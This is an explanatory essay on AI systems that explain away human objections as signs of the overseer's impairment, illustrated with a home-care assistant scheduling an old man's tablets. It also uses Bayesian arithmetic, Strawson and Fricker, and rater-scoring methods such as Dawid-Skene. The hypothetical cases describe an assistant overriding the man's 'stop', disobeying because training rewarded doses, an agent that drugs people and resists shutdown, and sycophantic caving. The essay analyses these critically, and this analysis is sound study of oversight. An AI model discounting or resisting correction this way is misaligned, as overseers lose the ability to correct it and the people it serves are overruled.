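# AI systems that reinterpret human objections as symptoms rather than corrections

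## Three ways a system can take an objection

AI systems that learn from people have to allow for human error, because people misread, get tired, press the wrong button and change their minds. But a system that expects mistakes can treat a person's protest as another mistake and carry on. In an example from online discussion among AI alignment researchers, a machine is highly confident that a woman loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it concludes that she has a cognitive bias against admitting how plain her preferences are, and it gives her vanilla. If it had been less confident, the same request might have led it to revise its estimate of her taste.

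An objection is any signal from a person that the system should stop, undo or change what it is doing, such as a spoken "no", a thumbs-down or a hand on the off switch. That person, here called the overseer, may be a user, a paid rater, an operator or a developer. A system can take the objection as a binding instruction and stop because the overseer said so. It can take it as evidence about the action, which may be wrong in a way the system missed. Or it can take it as a symptom of the condition of the overseer, who may be biased, upset, ill or exhausted. An objection counts as a correction when the system takes it as a reason to change course. A system discounts an objection when it gives the objection less weight, or none, because of what it believes about the overseer's reliability.

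### A man tells his assistant to stop

In a hypothetical case, a man in his late seventies lives alone with a home-care assistant, a program that runs his pill dispenser and reminders and can message his nurse. He is supposed to take a water tablet, which makes him urinate more, at eight every morning. He has missed several doses lately, so the assistant moves the tablet to nine at night, when he is nearly always home and awake. He sees the new time on the screen and tells the assistant to stop.

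If the assistant treats his word as binding, it immediately moves the tablet back to eight o'clock. It may then ask him why, and it may tell the nurse that the missed doses are still a problem. Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown without resisting or working around them, and a corrigible assistant would respond in roughly this way. But if an infection has left him delirious and he orders the assistant to cancel all his tablets, an assistant that always obeys helps him harm himself.

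If the assistant treats his objection as evidence about the action, it suspends the change and looks for what might be wrong with it. In this case, a water tablet at 9 p.m. will make him get up repeatedly during the night, and an old man walking to the bathroom in the dark can fall. The assistant had data on his missed doses but no information about his nights.

A system that takes an objection as evidence may still not stop, or even draw the right lesson. In a thought experiment about corrigibility, an agent aims to make people as happy as possible, and it has narrowed down what happiness might be to the effect of either an opiate or a stimulant. It starts giving people opiates. When they resist, the agent takes their resistance as evidence and switches to stimulants, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

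An assistant that treats the man's objection as a symptom keeps his tablet scheduled for nine without anyone checking the schedule. It logs an episode of agitation, speaks to him soothingly, may send his daughter a note about his mood, and gives less weight to what he says about his tablets the next day.

Developers ask for mixtures of these three approaches. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models to understand the intentions and values behind their instructions and to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". This is close to reading an objection as evidence, within binding limits.

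### Reading the action and the person together

Reading an objection as a symptom is not in itself a mistake, because a person's state affects what their words mean. A system can properly learn about both the action and the objector from a single objection. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 100 schedule changes are wrong for the man and the other 90 are fine. He is confused on 20 of the 100 occasions, and his confusion is unrelated to whether the change is good. When he is clear-headed, he objects to every wrong change and no others. When he is confused, he objects half the time, whatever the change.

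He will then object eighteen times. Eight of those are clear-headed objections to wrong changes. The other ten come from confusion, though one of them happens to be about a change that really was wrong. So the chance that a change is wrong rises from one in ten before he speaks to nine in eighteen once he objects. The chance that he is confused rises from one in five to ten in eighteen. When he says "stop", the assistant should think it more likely than before that he is confused, and also much more likely that it has made a mistake. Since the odds of a mistake are even and putting the tablet back has almost no downside, the assistant should put it back, and perhaps ask the nurse to look in on him.

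If the assistant instead assumes that the man is confused on sixty occasions in a hundred, the same arithmetic gives 34 objections, seven of which concern a wrong change. The chance that the change was wrong falls from a half to about a fifth, and the chance that he is confused rises to 88 percent. The man has said the same word, but the assistant's error model has changed. An error model is a set of assumptions about how often, when and in which direction a person's choices depart from what the person wants. If sixty is the true figure, the assistant is reasoning well. If the true figure is twenty, it fails by attributing the objection too much to his confusion and too little to its own action.

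A simple model of human error treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and make random mistakes less often when more is at stake. Other models include biases that push people's choices in a particular direction. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023), a survey, reports work in which noisily rational models performed significantly worse than models that included such biases. Describing human error in detail can therefore improve a system's performance considerably, but it also gives the system more ways to dismiss a person's objection as an error. For example, a system can attribute an objection to a bias against admitting to plain tastes only if its model includes that bias.

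Attributing an error to someone can also make their feedback more informative. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers cases where evaluators misjudge what they see, such as a robot hand that wins approval for sitting in front of a ball because it appears, from the evaluator's viewpoint, to have grasped it. The paper offers a theoretical proposal to model what the evaluator believes the system did and treat the feedback as a judgement of that believed behaviour. The approval then counts in favour of grasping balls, though some ambiguity about what the evaluator wants can remain. Suppose the man had misread his screen and thought the assistant had cancelled the tablet altogether. An assistant that works this out learns from his objection that he wants the tablet and that its own notice was unclear.

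### Reasoning with a person and managing one

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is about moral responsibility and whether determinism threatens it, but it draws a distinction that also fits these assistants well. Strawson asked what leads people to stop resenting someone who has hurt them. Some excuses concern the injury, such as that he didn't know or was pushed, and leave the offender's standing untouched. Others concern the offender, such as that he wasn't himself or is only a child. These invite people to see him differently and, in the extreme, to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, which treats a person as something to manage, handle, cure or train. He contrasted this with the participant attitude of people involved with one another, who can feel gratitude, anger or hurt. If your attitude towards someone is wholly objective, Strawson wrote, then though you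 may talk to him, "even negotiate with him, you cannot reason with ...", and can at most pretend to.

The assistant that logs agitation is in this position. It talks to the man and might bargain with him over the tablet, but nothing he could say about the tablet would affect when he gets it.

Strawson observed that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults as well as impaired ones, as an aid to policy, out of curiosity, or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". So a carer, human or otherwise, may start managing someone without having found anything wrong with them, perhaps because arguing has become tiresome.

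Strawson also described cases that mix the two attitudes. Parents treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to answer, and they gradually shift towards answering. A psychoanalyst suspends ordinary reactions to a patient in order to make that suspension unnecessary. If the man's memory is failing, his assistant may have to manage him on some evenings. Strawson's mixed cases suggest it is fair to ask whether the assistant is trying to get back to reasoning with him.

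### Reward models, assistance games and testimonial injustice

Three bodies of work deal with the weight that an objection should get, mostly without reference to one another. One concerns reward models. A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores then train another model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lays out the steps: people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one, the reward model learns to predict their picks, and a language model then trains to score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the usual form, if the reward model gives the two answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

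$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the favoured answer's chance to 88 percent. An objection can be lost in the remaining 12 percent, because the formula already allows for raters sometimes rejecting the favoured answer by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the preferences behind such scores as "noisy and potentially heterogeneous". A single dissenting click looks the same whether the rater made a mistake or wants something different from other raters.

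An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine serves a person's goals but must learn them from the person's behaviour. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a human and an assistant acting in a shared environment for a shared reward. The reward depends on parameters, written θ, that the assistant cannot observe and that have about $10^{400}$ possible settings in that paper's environment. The human's policy gives the probability of each human action, given the situation and θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the assistant's belief after an action depends on that whole policy, not only on the action. For the man and his tablet, "stop" is very informative if he would say it only when something was wrong, and uninformative if he would say it at random. Whether deferring to him is then the assistant's best choice depends on the same assumptions about his policy.

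In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than is due because of prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. There are many real cases in medicine, where doctors took a patient's refusal as part of the illness. Fricker does not count honest mistakes about a speaker, so a badly calibrated error model is not automatically an injustice. But an assistant that assumes the man is confused on sixty days in a hundred because he is 78, without having observed any such confusion in him, is treating him much as the father treated Marge.

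### Other ways of carrying on, and of giving way

An assistant can keep the tablet at nine and still reason with the man. It tells him it thinks he is mistaken, cites the missed doses as its reason, and leaves him a way to overrule it. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask for similar openness in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. When Claude declines all or part of a task, they write, it should act as "a transparent conscientious objector". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi considers openness about holding back to be a good rule for people as well.

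An assistant's tone is a poor guide to how it has taken an objection. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes engaging with a user's view from deferring to it, and notes that a model can praise and validate a user without changing its underlying judgement. The assistant can tell the man that his feelings make sense after it has discounted everything he said.

In plain disobedience, the assistant accepts that the man wants the old time and knows what he is talking about, but keeps the new time anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded it for doses taken. It may instead doubt his honesty, suspecting that he is hoarding tablets or that the voice belongs to a grandson who sells them. It can then ask for proof, and he can give it. One can also resent a liar, which on Strawson's account means still dealing with him as a participant. If the assistant doubts his judgement, he has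 a harder time defending himself, because every answer he gives comes from the judgement in question.

Sycophancy is the opposite error to unwarranted discounting, which gives an objection too little weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes the factual form of sycophancy as giving a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it warrants. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists a variety called "stance instability under pressure", in which a model drops a correct position because the user pushed back without new information or argument. The assistant would do this if it correctly told the man not to take two tablets to make up for a missed one, then agreed that he could once he raised his voice.

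Training against one of these errors may produce the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* identifies and removes a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open-source models, but warns that such interventions may make models less responsive to context in general. The trade-off may not be fixed. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model could not finish its reasoning, suppressing its tendency to cave in also suppressed its tendency to correct itself. This did not happen when the model had room to reason.

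Most of this research concerns what a model asserts. There it is fair to test an objection by whether it adds new information, since shouting does not make a claim about doses any truer. The test works badly for "stop". When the man refuses a tablet at nine at night, his refusal is itself information about what he will accept in his own home and his own body, and he does not have to give the assistant an argument for it to count.

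## How a confident system explains an objection away

The example of the hundred schedule changes showed that a single objection can make it more likely both that the man's new schedule is wrong and that he is confused. The more confident the assistant is in the schedule, the more it will attribute the objection to confusion, and it can do so while reasoning correctly. Under Bayes' rule, each possible explanation has a weight equal to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the new probabilities.

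### One objection

The figures here are invented for illustration, and this time a clear-headed person can make mistakes too. Before anyone speaks, the assistant thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its action is bad and, independently, a 20 percent chance that the person is impaired. A lucid person objects to a bad action 90 percent of the time and to a good one 5 percent of the time. An impaired person objects half the time, whatever the action. In a thousand such occasions, the assistant should expect 174 objections:

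| | Action bad | Action good |
|---|---|---|
| Person lucid | 36 | 38 |
| Person impaired | 5 | 95 |

Of these objections, 41 concern a bad action, so one objection raises the chance that the action is bad from 5 to 24 percent. A hundred come from an impaired person, so the chance that the person is impaired rises from 20 to 57 percent. If the assistant's error model had left out impairment, the same objection would have raised the chance of a bad action to 49 percent, about twice as high.

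Now that the man has spoken, the assistant can learn about the schedule from news about his state, which it could not do before. If a nurse examines him and finds him lucid, the chance that the schedule is bad rises to 49 percent. If she finds him confused, it drops back to exactly 5 percent. Likewise, if a pharmacist confirms that the schedule is good, the chance that the man is confused rises to 71 percent.

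*Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes this pattern, known as explaining away, as reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. A strong prior belief in the schedule has a similar but weaker effect to the pharmacist's confirmation. If the assistant had started with even odds on the schedule, one objection would have raised "bad" to 85 percent and left "impaired" almost unchanged at 21 percent. If it had started with a 1 percent chance of a bad action, the objection would have raised "bad" to only 6 percent and "impaired" to 68 percent.

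This all assumes that the two causes are independent. Wellman and Henrion note that confirming one cause can also make another more likely, which is the opposite of explaining away. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both patterns with a fever that several types of mosquito carry. If you have the fever and learn that one type bit you, a bite from another type becomes less likely. But if two types rarely bite and nearly always bite together, learning that one bit you can make a bite from the other more likely.

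The man's case could be like that of the paired mosquitoes, because a badly timed or wrongly dosed tablet might itself make him confused. Suppose that bad schedules cause confusion 60 percent of the time, while the overall rate of confusion stays at 20 percent. Then a nurse who finds him confused should triple her estimate of the chance that his schedule is bad, from 5 to 15 percent. An assistant that assumes his confusion is independent of whether the schedule is bad has ruled out, before he says anything, that it caused the confusion.

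Cruz and colleagues also report that people tend to explain away less than the probabilities warrant. A machine that applies the rule exactly may therefore discount an objection more heavily than a human carer who shares its assumptions.

### The same objection again

The man might repeat his objection. Suppose his state doesn't change and, given that state and whether the action is bad, each objection occurs independently at the rates above. The next table shows the chance that the action is bad, with the chance that he is impaired in brackets, under three assumptions about how often impaired people object.

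| Objections so far | Impaired people object 50% of the time | 90% of the time | 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% (57%) | 18% (71%) | 17% (72%) |
| 2 | 41% (59%) | 21% (83%) | 19% (84%) |
| 3 | 56% (46%) | 21% (83%) | 19% (85%) |
| 10 | 99% (1%) | 21% (83%) | 15% (90%) |
| 50 | over 99% (under 1%) | 21% (83%) | 6% (99%) |

In the 50 percent column, repeated objections change the system's conclusion. Someone who objected at random would soon fail to object, so a long run of objections is evidence that the person is lucid and the action is bad.

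In the 90 percent column, an impaired person is exactly as persistent as a lucid person with a real complaint. Repeated objections therefore rule out a lucid person objecting by mistake, but they can't distinguish impairment from a real complaint. The chance of a bad action never passes 21 percent however often the man objects, while the chance that he is impaired climbs towards 83 percent.

At 95 percent, impairment predicts repeated objections slightly better than a bad action does. The chance of a bad action peaks at the second objection, then falls back towards its starting value of 5 percent.

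The general rule takes a few symbols. Let $p$ be the prior chance that the action is bad and $\pi$ the prior chance that the person is impaired. A lucid person objects to a bad action with probability $a$ and to a good one with the smaller probability $b$. For an impaired person, the corresponding probabilities are $c_B$ and $c_G$. After $n$ objections, the odds that the action is bad are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{(1-\pi)\,a^n+\pi\,c_B^{\,n}}{(1-\pi)\,b^n+\pi\,c_G^{\,n}}$$

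As $n$ grows, the larger of the two rates on each line takes over. Repetition will eventually convince the system that the action is bad if the larger of $a$ and $c_B$ is greater than the larger of $b$ and $c_G$. The discounting seals itself when

$$c_G \ge a \quad\text{and}\quad c_G \ge c_B$$

The system assumes that an impaired person objects to a good action at least as persistently as anyone, lucid or impaired, objects to a bad one. Under this assumption, no number of objections will bring the system close to certainty that it is wrong. As long as neither prior is 0 or 1, the priors affect how high that belief gets and how fast it moves, but not whether the limit exists. If $c_G$, the rate at which an impaired person objects to a good action, is strictly larger than both of the other rates, the system's estimate of the chance that its action is bad falls towards zero as objections accumulate,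 and the man's protests eventually count as evidence that the assistant is right.

A system can be technically open to correction but still require too many objections to be useful to the person. If impaired people object to 95 percent of bad actions and 90 percent of good ones, repeated objections eventually persuade the system, but it takes 51 of them to bring "bad" past even odds. A low ceiling does no harm, however, if the system stops easily. An assistant that stops whenever it sees a 10 percent chance of a mistake would stop at the first objection in all three columns.

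Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the same structure in other settings. In one example, a laboratory tests a Roman pot for a trace element typical of British clay. The test is wrong 30 percent of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a maker who added the element deliberately, and such a pot tests positive 90 percent of the time wherever it was made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results in a row. Further positives point to the unusual maker instead, and confidence falls back to the initial 50 percent. It falls because 90 percent exceeds the 70 percent rate at which ordinary British pots test positive. They add that if the test result still depends slightly on origin in the unusual maker's pots, confidence falls and then recovers, eventually approaching certainty.

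They also considered witnesses at police line-ups, using error rates from experiments. If one line-up in ten thousand has a bias that affects every witness, making each one 90 percent likely to pick the suspect regardless of guilt, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

Objections from several people are much stronger evidence when any impairments are independent. If three people object to the assistant's action, each with an independent 20 percent chance of impairment, the chance that the action is bad reaches 91 percent under the 50 percent assumption. Under the 90 percent assumption it reaches 78 percent, compared with 21 percent when one man objects. The same figures apply to one man who objects on three occasions, if his state on each occasion is independent of his state on the others. But if a system attributes all the protests to one shared condition,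 such as panic, the figures in the table apply again.

### Agents that judge a source by what it says

Philosophers have studied a more general version of this problem, in which someone hears a report from a source of unknown reliability. The best way to learn how reliable a source is is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true, as manufacturers do with pregnancy tests. When that isn't possible, people can judge the source by how well its report fits what they already believe. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you might become very slightly more inclined to believe it and considerably less inclined to trust the stranger. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) provides some of the evidence that people reason this way.

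Two formal models of the strategy dominate the literature, and Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare them. In the model from Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a source either always reports the truth or answers at random, and the listener doesn't know which. Suppose the source asserts a claim that the listener believes with probability $h$, and the listener's prior trust in the source is $r$. If random sources assert the claim half the time, the new level of trust is

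$$r'=\frac{hr}{hr+\tfrac12(1-r)}$$

The assistant starts with a 5 percent chance that the action is bad ($h = 0.05$) and 80 percent trust in the man ($r = 0.8$). After a single objection, its trust in him falls to 29 percent, and the chance that the action is bad rises to 32 percent. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports the model as a description of how people revise their trust in a source.

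The philosopher Erik Olsson's model, from 2011, allows every degree of reliability, including sources that are wrong more often than right. The listener spreads belief over possible reliabilities $x$ from 0 to 1, with average $t$. When the source asserts the claim, the listener updates to

$$h'=\frac{th}{th+(1-t)(1-h)}$$

and multiplies the weight on each $x$ by $xh+(1-x)(1-h)$, so that surprising reports shift weight towards low reliability. Merdes and colleagues start the listener with an average trust of two thirds, in a distribution that leans towards reliable sources.

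If such a listener starts with a 5 percent belief that the action is bad, the man's first objection raises that belief to 9.5 percent and lowers the listener's average trust in him to 0.52. A second objection raises the belief to 10.4 percent and lowers trust to 0.43. The listener now thinks the man is wrong more often than right, so his third objection counts in favour of the action and lowers the belief to 8.1 percent. Every later objection lowers it further.

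That reversal depends on a shortcut. The usual step-by-step version of Olsson's model treats beliefs about the claim and about the source as independent, although they no longer are after the first report. Merdes and colleagues therefore call its agents naive Bayesians, whose conclusions can depend on the order of the reports. If the listener kept all three objections and weighed them together against its starting assumptions, the chance of a bad action would be 17 percent and rising. A designer can easily build the shortcut into a machine by storing a running "reliability score" and discarding the history.

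Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations, updating them step by step. In each run, an agent received ten reports on one claim from one source. They varied the source's true reliability and the base rate at which the claim was true from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each combination a thousand times. They scored the agent's final belief by its squared distance from the truth and compared this score with that of an agent whose trust stayed fixed at 0.66. The design extends the one in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018).

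Agents that began with even odds on the claim gained surprisingly little from revising their trust, ending up about as accurate as the agent with fixed trust. Neither model could detect a consistent liar, although Olsson's can represent one. When the agents knew the true base rate, Olsson's model did better with sources that were usually wrong. But when the base rate was extreme and the source was highly reliable, it did worse than both fixed trust and the same model without the base rate. Merdes and colleagues write that at extreme base rates these agents "virtually ignore the data". A confident assistant with a sensible overseer is in a similar position, since it also holds a strong prior belief and hears from a reliable source.

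In *Knowledge through social networks* (2024), Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow let groups of 30, 60 or 90 such agents gather evidence and talk to one another for 50 rounds. Each agent had a double that saw the same evidence from the world but never communicated. A group counted as polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9 percent sure of the claim and another more than 99.9 percent sure of its opposite. Groups of isolated agents with fixed trust never polarised. Revising trust was enough to produce polarisation without communication. Communication produced more, and the two could amplify each other, more so in larger groups. The effect on accuracy was again small.

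Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, found that communicating agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first than those who didn't. When sources were right 66 percent of the time, the agents with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the trust-revising groups had settled into lasting disagreement. The three researchers could not fully agree on whether the early speed justified the later setback, though it might when danger is immediate.

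### How far the updating is rational

Judging people partly by what they say has a good defence. If the assumed rates are right, Bayes' rule gives the smallest expected squared error of any way of revising beliefs, so an assistant that refused to consider impairment would be less accurate on average. The simulated agents aimed only at accuracy, and Hahn and colleagues stress that behaviour that looks like motivated reasoning can arise without any motive. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, reports that in one such model the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions but can beat a fixed guess when the agent's background knowledge is accurate enough.

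In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed Gloria Stewart, who reportedly guessed 9,410 cards correctly in 37,100 trials, where chance would give about 7,420. Jaynes remained unconvinced that she was telepathic, because he considered error, trickery and selective reporting all more probable beforehand, and any of them could have produced the same score. Higher scores would only have made him more suspicious of deception. He accepted that, as a result, "a person may tell the truth and not be believed" by people who are reasoning consistently. When Laplace was young, for example, educated people wrongly dismissed reports of meteorites falling from the sky.

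Jaynes and a colleague announced a method that improved the resolution of certain signals by orders of magnitude, and other scientists at first didn't believe them. The two gave away the software so that doubters could try it on data of their own choosing, and scientists came to accept the method. Sharing the software gave doubters evidence that didn't depend on trusting Jaynes, which repeating the claim would not have done.

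For a single action, then, the harm comes from assuming that an impaired person would object just as persistently whether or not anything was wrong, which means that $c_G$ is high and $c_B$ is no higher. Neither Bayes' rule nor the suspicion of impairment causes the harm by itself. The assistant cannot use the man's objections to correct $c_G$. To measure it, the assistant would need cases where it knew, from something other than the objection, that the person was impaired and the action was good. Some philosophers would restrict the inference itself, by not letting a disagreement count as proof that the other party is unreliable.

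The assistant's confidence in itself can do the same damage over many actions, even if impaired people object only half the time. Suppose the man objects to three different changes in a row, his state stays the same, and the assistant gives each change its usual 95 percent chance of being good. After he objects, the assistant puts the chance that the change is bad at 24 percent for the first change, 10 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. It puts the chance that he is impaired at 57 percent after the first objection, 88 percent after the second and 98 percent after the third. The assistant expects a lucid person to object to about 9 percent of its changes, so anyone who objects much more often seems impaired to it. Algorithms that score paid raters by their agreement with an estimated right answer can make a related mistake.

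Now suppose the assistant is much worse at scheduling than it thinks, and half its changes are bad. Out of ten changes, a lucid man objects to the five bad ones and accepts the five good ones. From these ten responses, the assistant will calculate a 98 percent chance that he is impaired if it never finds out how the changes turned out, but about a one in 1,900 chance if it does.

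## How methods for noisy raters turn dissent into error

Companies that train language models pay many people to compare answers, and when two raters disagree, often nobody checks who was right. The company is then in a similar position to the assistant that never learns how its schedule changes turned out. It still has to decide how much each label should count, so it judges labels by how reliable their raters seem, and it has to estimate that reliability from the labels themselves.

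### What one dissenting label does

During training, the software adjusts a reward model's scores to reduce a quantity called the loss. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives the standard form for a pair of answers, in which $P$ is the probability that the formula given earlier assigns to the rater's actual choice:

$$L=-\ln P$$

Surprising choices therefore produce a larger loss. Suppose the model favours one answer by two points. The loss is 0.13 if the rater agrees and 2.13 if the rater disagrees. A label's pull on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.12 for agreement and 0.88 for dissent, so one dissent pulls about seven times as hard as one agreement.

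This makes mistakes damaging, and raters do make them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, list lapses of attention, unclear guidelines, and fatigue on long or complex tasks among the causes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, measured the effect by flipping 20 percent of the training labels in three public datasets. On a dataset of safety judgements, ordinary training produced a mean squared error of 0.089 on unflipped test labels. A method that drops suspect labels reduced the error to 0.057. A language model trained on the cleaner rewards also behaved more safely, and its score on one set of toxic prompts rose from 0.217 to 0.268. A developer who takes every label at face value therefore gets a worse model and lets careless raters take influence away from careful ones.

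But a correct dissent pulls just as hard as a mistaken one.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

The classic method for scoring raters comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. In one example, five anaesthetists had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

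If you knew the true labels, you could count each rater's mistakes. If you knew each rater's error rates, you could work out which labels are probably true. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess about the labels and then goes back and forth:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treating those guesses as true, calculate how common each true label is, and how often each rater gives each label to items of each kind.
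3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes it out in a form equivalent to this, where $q_k$ is how common true label $k$ is and $z_m$ is the label that rater $m$ gave:

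$$P(\text{true label is }k)\ \propto\ q_k\prod_m P(z_m\mid k)$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the method amounts to a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out. With two possible labels and a single accuracy $a$ for each rater, a vote has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which is zero for a rater who is right half the time.

In an invented case, five people mark ten answers from a medication assistant as safe or unsafe. Four agree on every answer. The fifth, a retired nurse, agrees with them on seven but correctly marks the other three unsafe, because she knows the suggested drugs are dangerous in combination.

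The majority vote sides with the four on every answer, so their estimated accuracy is 1.0 and the nurse's is 0.7. An accuracy of 1.0 would give infinite weight, so this example caps accuracy at 0.99. Each of the four then has a weight of 4.6, and the nurse has a weight of 0.85. On each disputed answer, the votes for "safe" add up to 18.4 against her 0.85. If safe and unsafe answers are equally common, the odds that the answer is safe are about 41 million to one. Further rounds produce the same result because these labels give the same accuracies.

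If she had rightly objected to six of the ten answers, the software would have estimated her accuracy at 0.4 and given her a weight of −0.41. It would then have flipped her votes, counting each "unsafe" from her as slight evidence that the answer was safe.

Another possible explanation for the ten answers is that the nurse is always right and the other four are each right 70 percent of the time. With those accuracies, her vote (4.6) outweighs the other four combined (3.4). The method rejects this explanation because it assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. Under that assumption, four people are very unlikely to make the same three mistakes, and the labels are about 90 million times more probable if the nurse is the one who is wrong.

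But if the four all learned the job from a training sheet that left out drug interactions, they are in effect one rater. Both explanations then fit the labels equally well, so we can't tell from the labels alone who is right.

Checking a few answers may not change the method's result on the others. Suppose a pharmacist confirms that the nurse was right about two of the three. With those two answers fixed, the method rates each of the four at about 0.8 and the nurse at about 0.9. On the third, it still favors the answer the four gave, at odds of about 25 to one. It would favor the nurse's answer if it counted the four as a single rater.

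*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of such methods, includes a real example in which three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. According to the fitted model, reader 2 missed 36 percent of true cases and raised false alarms on 3.5 percent of healthy men, while the other two missed about a quarter of true cases and raised false alarms on about 1 percent of healthy men.

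In 59 men, only reader 2 saw thickening. By the model's estimates, each had about a 6 percent chance of having the condition, compared with about 27 percent for men in whom only reader 1 saw thickening.

Walter and Irwig wrote that reader 2 might be less accurate or might be using different diagnostic strategies, and that correlated errors by readers 1 and 3 would also fit the figures. They did not conclude that reader 2 was the worst of the three. The method needs at least three readers to estimate all its parameters, and three leave no spare information for testing whether the model fits. A fourth reader would have made that test possible.

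The method can still be useful. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends it when individual raters have systematic biases, and notes that it beats majority voting when their patterns of error differ. An extension called GLAD also estimates how hard each item is, so that dissenting on a hard item lowers a rater's estimated reliability less. If the nurse had been clicking at random on a tenth of the items, either method would have been right to give her answers less weight. But both assume that each item has one true label, and both infer it mainly from the raters' agreement.

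### When a group sees something else

For some tasks, it is wrong to assume that each item has one true label. Kraus and Kroll describe a range of tasks. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different totals, at least one of them has made a mistake. If they label an ambiguous image, guidelines help, but reasonable people will still sometimes differ. If they identify sexist or political language, they have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is information that a developer should keep.

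Kraus and Kroll consider some labels less valid than others, since tired and confused people make mistakes on subjective tasks too. But they warn against treating agreement as proof of quality. They retell how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers aimed for and achieved high agreement between labellers, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

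MACE, a 2013 model common in language research, goes further than Dawid and Skene in treating disagreement as failure. It assumes that a rater either gives the true label or "spams", which means labeling the item out of personal habit, regardless of its content. A rater who reliably notices something that most others miss will therefore look like a spammer.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes the assumption that each item has one true label. Its statistical model allows each known group of raters its own true label for each item, while still estimating how often each individual spams. If members of a group dissent together, the model can treat this as a different view rather than carelessness.

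They tested it on simulated raters, so they knew each rater's real competence. They split 150 raters into a majority of 80 percent and a minority of 20 percent, and collected five binary labels for each of 500 items. Across many runs, they varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25 percent.

NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more often, MACE, majority voting and three other older methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's view, while staying accurate about the majority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. Ivey and colleagues conclude that a developer who uses the older methods may mistake good raters for bad ones.

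NUTMEG works only if each rater's group is known, and it assumes that everyone in a group shares one correct answer. Small groups need many more labels. With a minority of 30 percent, five labels per item were enough for 92 percent accuracy on the minority's views, but with a minority of 10 percent even fifteen would not have been enough. On real data, sorting raters by age, race, gender or education improved predictions of how people rate politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

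The retired nurse would also get little help from it. If the model grouped her by age or education, probably nobody else in her group would know about the drugs, and her dissent would still look like spam. If she were a group of her own, the model would have nobody to check her against. Even a large group of nurses would only establish that the three answers are unsafe *according to nurses*, when the drug combinations are dangerous for everyone. Treating dissent as one group's perspective suits differences of taste, but it understates a dissent that reports a fact.

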